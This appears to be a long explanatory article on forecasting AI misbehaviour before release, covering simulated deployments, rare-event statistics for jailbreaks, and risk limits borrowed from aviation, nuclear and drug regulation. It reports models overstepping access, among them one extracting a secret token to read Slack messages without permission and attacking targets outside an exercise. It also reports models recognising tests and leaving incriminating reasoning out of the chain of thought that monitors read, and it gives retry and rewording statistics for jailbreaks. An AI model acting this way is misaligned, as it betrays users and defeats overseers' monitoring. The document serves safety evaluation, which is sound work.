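OpenAI gave conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including coding problems and mathematics competitions, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

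OpenAI also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about graders or monitoring. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 76% of the tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Low rates of misbehaviour on such tests are hard to interpret. The rates in the simulation are much easier to trust, at least for ordinary chat.

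The simulated rate is slightly lower than the real one, which is odd. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives a possible explanation. Models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed, and these events may be less common in a simulation without realistic tools. If so, the simulation omits some situations in which a model might also misbehave.

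### Simulating coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, servers and databases that constantly change. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems isn't safe, since it might delete something or leak a password. OpenAI instead has another language model write the result each tool would have returned.

OpenAI tried this before releasing GPT-5.5, using about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex. To make the simulated tool results realistic, it let the simulator see the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool results and read from some network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated version of each task and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them,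 close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so other judges might find flaws that this one missed.

GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were close to its real ones, just about within the margins of error. GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the last turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

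Flags at level 3 or above fell 53%, from 73 for Sol (0.135% of tasks) to 34 for Astra (0.063%). Neither received a level 4 flag. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73 less than once in 3,000 tests. If the flags are independent, the true fall could plausibly be from 30% to 69%. However, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

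A more serious concern is that Astra's flags may not be comparable with Sol's. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra could therefore get fewer flags even if it misbehaved just as often. This matters more for subtle misbehaviour, such as doing deliberately poor work, than for obviously destructive actions, which a monitor can usually spot without the reasoning.

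Evaluation awareness is also a bigger problem here than in ordinary chat. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. That is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out cases in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The simulation was also less convincing than the one for GPT-5.5, since the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

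External testers had similar difficulties. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Ordinary tasks may also be too easy to bring out the worst behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute couldn't tell to what extent Astra attacked these targets because it suspected they were fake. Even so, if many users of a new deployment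 give the model tasks like these, a flag rate from everyday office coding could badly understate the risk.

OpenAI treats the Codex result mainly as evidence about use inside the company. It published the system card on release day, so the original card couldn't include the last step of the method, the comparison with what Astra then did in real use. The updates it lists up to 29 September don't mention this comparison either.

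The method also regenerates only one turn of each task. In preliminary experiments with chat, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but an agent that works for hours can get into situations that no single turn would reveal. In a later post about long-running agents, OpenAI recommends that tests match real tasks in length as well as content.

### Can outsiders run the simulation?

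ChatGPT's conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. They can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether these older conversations can predict how current models behave. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check the forecasts against real traffic.

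The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. In the main study, which used three of these models, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an auditor relying on them would pick the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

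The old conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in actual use, although no earlier model had behaved that way. This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal faults that earlier models didn't have. But WildChat worked badly for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, where the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they don't much resemble a long coding task.

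Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for alignment testing, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri stages elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely be measuring common faults, such as making things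 up or complying too readily. If so, the ranking would be little help in predicting rare and dangerous failures.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure the errors in forecasts from WildChat only for OpenAI's models, because other companies' traffic is private. WildChat's conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, so they may suit OpenAI's models better than its competitors' models. Another company could test this by replaying WildChat with its own model and comparing the forecasts with its real rates. It could publish the errors without releasing any conversations.

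## What changes when users retry or search for the rare response?

Replayed conversations show what happens when people use a chatbot in the ordinary way. Someone who wants a particular harmful answer may instead keep asking after each refusal. If a prompt gets an unsafe response with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe response in *k* attempts is:

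1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

At *p* = 0.16%, the chance of at least one success is 15% in 100 attempts and 80% in 1,000. A failure rate that looks negligible in a test may therefore offer little protection against someone who can automate thousands of requests.

Kadadekar's 0.16% estimate for batching shows how the formula can mislead, because it is the share of comparisons that flipped, not the chance that any given prompt fails. If 0.16% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, resending a prompt that doesn't fail 1,000 times will never produce a failure, but trying 1,000 different prompts has an 80% chance of finding at least one that fails.

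### Every prompt has its own failure rate

The table compares three imaginary models that all fail on 0.16% of single attempts. It gives the chance that somebody who picks a prompt at random and keeps resending it gets at least one unsafe response:

| Attempts | Every prompt fails 0.16% of the time | Failure rates vary widely | 0.16% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
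| 100 | 15% | 9% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 25% | 0.16% |

In the middle model, half of the prompts fail less than about once in 100,000 attempts, and about one in 20 fails more than 1% of the time. (The rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 62.4.)

A test that samples one response per prompt can't distinguish these models. Suppose the old version behaves like the model in the last column and the candidate like the one in the first. The average failure rate hasn't changed, so a paired test would find no net regression, and ordinary traffic would produce no more unsafe responses than before. But someone who resends one request 1,000 times would now get at least one unsafe response 80% of the time instead of 0.16%.

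Real models usually resemble the middle column. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on several commercial models and on Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts took far more attempts to succeed. Llama 3 8B was the exception because it had no such resistant prompts, and the attack succeeded on every one within the allowed number of attempts.

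Users can get a harmful response by retrying, even without a jailbreak. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

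Grader mistakes could account for some of this increase. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The result for Olmo suggests that this grader makes mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses. But its error rate may differ between models, so somebody should read the flagged responses before attributing the 74.0% to Llama's behavior.

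Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 45% chance with the most effective rewording. Sending the original 25 times would produce a harmful answer about 0.5% of the time, while sending each rewording once would produce one at least 45% of the time. For Phi-4, another of the five models tested, the most effective rewording of the same request raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on one wording per request.

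### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer can't test every wording that users will think of, but the tested prompts give some information about the untested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a method for using that information. The method starts from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion may both get refusals in a test.

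Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would take a very large number of samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it doesn't count responses that give the same information in other words.

They use elicitation probabilities to define three kinds of risk:

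- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one unsafe response when each of the *n* prompts gets one response. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Suppose 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. The aggregate risk is 63%, although no single prompt is much use to an attacker. If instead one prompt has a probability of 90% and the rest have zero, the aggregate risk is 90%, and anyone who learns that prompt can use it repeatedly. A filter that blocks that prompt would remove the risk in the second case, but blocking any one prompt in the first case would hardly reduce it.

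To forecast these risks for a larger number of prompts, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after they convert each elicitation probability to a score:

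score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The highest scores then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. The tenth highest marks the top 1% of prompts, so it is roughly the highest probability one would expect from 100 prompts. To keep the arithmetic short, this example draws the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten of the highest values.

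A straight line in the scores means that −log<sub>10</sub> *p*, which is 6 for one in a million, shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | −log<sub>10</sub> *p* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
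| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. It reaches an elicitation probability of 1% at about 51,000 prompts, so about one prompt in 51,000 should exceed 1%.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest measured probability had been one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about one in 340. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces the influence of any single prompt, but ten is still a small sample.

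### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the harmful information. The researchers then used a small sample of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk in a much larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

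Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a miss like that can mean predicting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion. An error of that size would matter much more for a probability near 1%.

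The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. An unbiased method would do so half of the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the worst ones, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The Gumbel method's advantage over the baseline was largest for behaviour frequency, where its typical error was a factor of six or seven and the baseline's was in the thousands.

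The method also worked in smaller experiments that were closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the harmful answer. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing that word. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that a model's choice from a list may differ from what it would do in a real task.

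The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Prompts from past users may meet the first assumption reasonably well, at least until people find new uses for the model. The second assumption is much harder to defend, because a determined attacker reads each refusal and changes the next prompt. When that happens, the forecast is likely to be too low.

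The largest test of aggregate risk covered 500,000 prompts, whereas a large chatbot receives billions of messages a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale but haven't tested it. With errors of a factor of ten, the method also can't detect a small regression between two versions, so it is better suited to checking whether a model has a dangerous weakness at all.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their rewordings. They estimated the risk for 30% of the prompts and used those estimates to predict, with good results, the chance that the worst of *n* others would exceed a threshold. But they split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request presumably ended up in both groups, and predicting the risk of a new request would be harder.

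### Finding rare responses with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues suggested *importance sampling* as a way to measure elicitation probabilities from fewer responses, and Angell and colleagues have since developed it. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, sample responses from this altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model writes a harmful response with a probability of one in 100 and the original would write it with a probability of one in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a response. The method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

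The weighting is correct on average, but it works badly if the altered model almost never writes some of the responses the original could give. A modest sample will then usually miss them, making the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request. That is too few to confirm a probability far below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

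In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution. They generated a billion responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to learn what its rare responses look like. They tested whether other methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, could produce a realistic selection of those rare responses. None did so accurately with little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving early, while the most accurate one needed millions of runs of the model, many of them to find examples by ordinary sampling.

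The tests used short responses and simple features, such as profanity or a switch of language, and how well altering the activations worked depended mostly on the feature. These limits don't refute Angell's results, but they mean that a developer should check the method on each kind of harm, using cases common enough to count directly.

Another approach resembles *stratified sampling*, in which a pollster interviews extra people from a small group and then gives each of them less weight. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea while the model is still writing. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 responses, and its internal activations suggest that ten of them are heading towards compliance. The method divides its work equally between those ten and the other 990, continuing the ten in 500 different ways and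 keeping only 500 of the rest. Each continuation of the ten counts as one fiftieth of a response. If 25 of these continuations are harmful, and no other responses are, the estimated rate is 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would probably have found one harmful response or none.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the responses, although poor grouping makes it noisier. An evaluator can also change the definition of "harmful" afterwards and reuse the same responses. Reusing them may fail with importance sampling, because the altered model was designed to produce responses that are harmful under the old definition.

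For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use *multilevel splitting*, which could break a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. They tested it on models with one to four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. Their method was generally the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. For a harm as serious as a nerve agent, a developer could reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

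A developer may also want to know how many times a user can try a prompt before the model gives an unsafe response. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a minimum number of safe responses that will, with high probability, come before the first unsafe one. For example, if a prompt produces an unsafe response 0.16% of the time, there is a 95% chance that the first 32 responses will all be safe.

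Most of these methods need the model's weights or internal activations, so the developer can use them but an outside auditor usually can't. Angell and colleagues write that their method could guide deployment decisions, but they don't describe a release in which it did. Jones and colleagues also intended their method for developers, but Anthropic had already released the chat models they tested.

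### Why developers report a budget of attempts

An attacker usually needs only one success, so some developers report results for a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using automated attackers that converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. Astra passes a test of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If it refuses 99 times and helps once, it fails the 100-attempt test.

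OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models against attackers that adapt, unlike those in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more convincing. The test left out the classifiers that also protect the real product, so the results should overstate an attacker's chances against it.

The same system card reports OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection attacks, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for an agent. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Even at the higher rate, if every attack had the same 0.21% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks would succeed.

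An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with a different set of prompt injections. It estimated that an attacker who made 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The success rate for one number of attempts doesn't show what the rate would be with more. The 8.5% could mean that every attempt in every scenario has about a 0.6% chance of success, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost always succeed. It could also mean that the attack always works in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't raise the rate. Results for several numbers of attempts help distinguish these cases, and the system card also shows Gray Swan's estimates for one and ten attempts.

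The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was less successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. The ranking of two versions of a model could change in the same way, so a developer that compares them on single attempts may choose the one that is easier to break with repeated attempts.

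Feng and colleagues also propose a way to predict results for many attempts per request from a test with fewer. They assume that the chance of a harmful response varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, and they estimate its first parameter, *α*, from the test. The share of requests that still haven't produced a harmful response then shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *N* is the number of attempts per request. If 40% of requests have produced one within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × (100/1,000)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 70%.

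The predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simple baseline was off by 12.04 points. The estimated *α* applies only to the requests, attack, model and grader tested, so a developer has to estimate it again for each candidate model.

Even an accurate prediction may overstate what an attacker gains. The grader in these tests recognises a success at once, but someone who doesn't know how to make a poison may not be able to tell a working recipe from a wrong one. Attempts on a real service also aren't independent if the developer responds to them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, so early failures can make later attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker can partly avoid this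 by using several accounts. If the attacker has downloaded the model's weights, there is no account to flag and no limit on attempts.

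## How does the severity of the harm set the tolerable rate?

Two releases can each add 290 unsafe responses a day, as the batching example did on the imaginary chat service, and still deserve opposite decisions. The standard way to combine how often a harm happens with how bad it is is to multiply the two:

expected loss = number of incidents × average harm per incident

Suppose the 290 responses are mildly offensive jokes, and reading one is about as bad as losing a dollar. The release then does $290 of harm a day, or about $106,000 a year.

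Suppose instead that each of the 290 responses gives usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. No real service would get that many requests for such help, but keeping the count fixed isolates the effect of severity. Nearly all recipients would do nothing with the help. If one response in 10 million led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the attack killed 10,000 people, there would be one attack every 94 years, or about 106 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death, the loss is about $1.06 billion a year, 10,000 times the loss from the jokes. The two losses would be equal if the service gave only about eleven weapon responses a year.

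### Why some harms get a cap

Hardly anyone would accept eleven usable weapon recipes a year because a calculation equates them with 106,000 bad jokes. The calculation depends on a guess of one in 10 million. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the 290 daily responses would cause about 10,600 deaths a year instead of 106.

Adding all harms into one total also lets a developer trade one harm for another. If one recipe counts as much as 10,000 offensive jokes, a candidate that gives out 20 more recipes a year and tells 200,001 fewer offensive jokes counts as an improvement. The people who might die in an attack gain nothing from the drop in offensive jokes, and many of them never used the service.

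A developer can avoid such trades by sorting harms into severity tiers. It can weigh offensive text against the benefits of the release. For harms to individuals, such as dangerous medical advice, it can limit the net increase for each group of users. For help with mass killing, it can cap the rate regardless of improvements elsewhere.

Caps have drawbacks too. No test can show that a rate is zero, so a cap of zero is either unenforceable or a ban on releasing anything. Caps also make the release decision depend heavily on which tier a response is put in. Somebody has to decide whether a detailed answer about a toxic chemical counts as chemistry or weapons help, and a team that wants to launch will be tempted to choose the less severe tier.

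### Aviation: a probability for each class of harm

Aircraft regulators have matched severity to probability for decades. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current guidance on aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration uses these classes:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
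| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The rate of failures with no effect on safety has no limit. The limit falls by a factor of 100 from one row to the next. If a crash kills 200 people and a hazardous failure kills two, both limits allow the same expected number of deaths, so the scale is roughly consistent with the multiplication above.

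The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking all the hazards together against that total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

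An AI developer can't copy the FAA's number, because a flight hour and a chatbot message are very different units. On a hypothetical service with a billion messages a day, one catastrophic response per billion messages means one every day. The FAA's verbal definition is more useful. A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. If the hypothetical service were allowed an expected 0.1 catastrophic responses a year, the rate would be about one in 3.7 trillion messages. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 11 trillion trials without a catastrophic response to demonstrate that rate.

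Aircraft makers don't rely on testing to prove such rates either. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and it treats multiple failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent. The equivalent for a chatbot is at least two safeguards between a user and a weapon recipe. If the model wrongly answers one request in 1,000 and a filter independently misses one in 1,000, only one request in a million gets through. But if the filter misses half of the requests that fool the model, one in 2,000 gets through, which is still half the model's own rate.

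### Nuclear power: limits on the change itself

A nuclear plant that wants to alter its equipment or procedures faces a question much like a developer's, because the change may make a very rare disaster slightly more likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its limits in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. They apply to the calculated frequency of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material, both per reactor per year:

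| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
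| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for releases are ten times stricter because a release can kill people outside the plant quickly, whereas the reactor building may contain the effects of a damaged core. The limits derive from the NRC's safety goals, under which a plant should add only about 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. The NRC allows only small increases in risk, rather than letting plants use up the whole gap between their present risk and the legal minimum of protection, because risk calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing. It also treats the limits as approximate and examines a proposal more closely as its calculated risk approaches them.

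An AI developer could use the same structure. Suppose it decides that its service may give at most 20,000 unsafe responses of moderate severity a day. Using the NRC's proportions, it could accept an increase of up to 1% of that limit (200 a day) without much further analysis. For an increase between 1% and 10% (200 to 2,000 a day), it would first have to show that the total stays within the limit. An increase of 290 a day falls in this middle band.

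The nuclear limits may soon change. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to complete a *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a proposed rule for changes that plants make without asking the NRC first. Such a change could add at most 5 in 10 million to the yearly frequency of core damage and 5 in 100 million to that of large releases, which is half the lowest limits in the 2018 guide. A stricter limit makes sense when nobody outside the plant checks the calculation beforehand. The same reasoning could also apply to AI developers, who mostly approve their own releases.

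### Britain: as low as reasonably practicable

A numerical limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk below the limit, but British law does. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed in an underground collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is the basis of the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

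In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above one in 1,000 for workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable because it adds almost nothing to the ordinary chance of dying. Between these levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The regulator also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable above one in 5,000 a year.

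Applied to AI, the rule would often require a fix even when a regression is within the margin. The repair that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues made to their mixture-of-experts model slowed it only slightly. Under ALARP, a developer would find it hard to justify skipping such a repair, whatever the size of the regression.

American nuclear regulation may be moving away from this idea. AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, reports that a draft NRC rule would delete a comparable instruction about limiting radiation exposure, but the draft keeps the assumption that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer.

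### Drug trials: a margin based on what the old treatment achieves

When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the old one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, explains how to choose the non-inferiority margin for such a trial. The margin depends on how much good the old drug does, so there is no standard number.

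Suppose earlier trials showed that the old drug prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo. The margin can't be larger than ten, or a useless drug could pass. The FDA calls this upper limit M1. In practice, the trial uses a smaller margin, M2, which is based on clinical judgment about how much of the benefit must be preserved. With an M2 of five, the new drug passes if the trial rules out five or more extra strokes per 1,000. A drug can therefore pass even if the trial shows it is worse than the old one, as long as the trial also shows that the difference is smaller than M2.

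The FDA's guidance covers non-inferiority trials that test whether a drug works, and it makes no recommendation on using them to assess safety. But an AI developer can treat refusal of harmful requests as the benefit and a version of the model without safety training as the placebo. If that version answers 90% of harmful requests and the released model answers 2%, M1, the full benefit of safety training, is 88 points. Preserving half of that benefit would let a candidate model answer 46% of harmful requests, which is far too many. For AI, the margin therefore has to depend on the severity of the harm rather than on a fixed share of the benefit.

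The FDA's concept of *assay sensitivity* applies better to AI models. If the old drug did not work in a particular trial, matching it would not show that a new drug works. Similarly, two models can look equally safe because the test prompts are too weak to cause failures in either. Developers can check for this by also testing the version without safety training, which should fail often. If it rarely fails, the prompts are too weak. This check harms no one, whereas a placebo group in a trial of a life-saving drug would put patients at risk.

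### Twenty small steps

Small increases in the rate of unsafe responses can add up over successive releases. If each of twenty releases is up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, the last could be two points worse than the original version. On the imaginary service, which receives a million harmful requests a day, each release could add as many as 1,000 unsafe responses a day. Together, the twenty releases could add 20,000, doubling the number the service started with, even though no release exceeded its limit.

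Two points is the worst case, because a candidate that is worse by the entire margin rarely passes a proper non-inferiority test, and some releases will be improvements. But a candidate that is 0.05 points worse passes a test of 31,000 prompts about a third of the time, so a developer that keeps producing such candidates will eventually have one that passes.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A slightly worse drug becomes the standard treatment, then the next drug only has to be nearly as good as that one, and so on. The FDA reduces the danger by tying the margin to the comparison drug's advantage over a placebo. If the first drug prevents ten strokes and its successor only five, the third drug's M1 is five instead of ten. This should stop the sequence from ending in a drug that does nothing, but the benefit can still shrink at every step. Always comparing with the best available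 drug protects patients better.

The NRC asks plants to report the combined effect of earlier changes that their risk model doesn't yet include, and to discuss the trend if a result comes close to a limit. The ceiling on total risk matters more, because limits on single changes would never stop a plant from adding up small increases. A plant with a core damage frequency of one in 20,000 could make about 50 changes, each just under the lowest limit, before it reached the ceiling of one in 10,000. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the 2026 proposal would also apply the ceilings to changes that plants make on their own authority.

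A developer could set a total allowance and divide it among releases, as the British regulators did with Concorde's failures. If five releases a year share an allowance of 0.1 points, each gets 0.02 points. But testing for a margin five times smaller takes 25 times as many prompts, about 775,000 instead of 31,000.

Comparing every candidate with a *fixed reference model*, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, avoids this. The developer keeps one old version, runs it on the same prompts and with the same grader as each candidate, and allows a total worsening of no more than 0.1 points. The twentieth release then has to meet the same standard as the second. The main statistical drawback is that a much older model's results differ from the candidate's on more prompts. If they differ on 5% of prompts instead of 0.5%, the test needs about 310,000 prompts.

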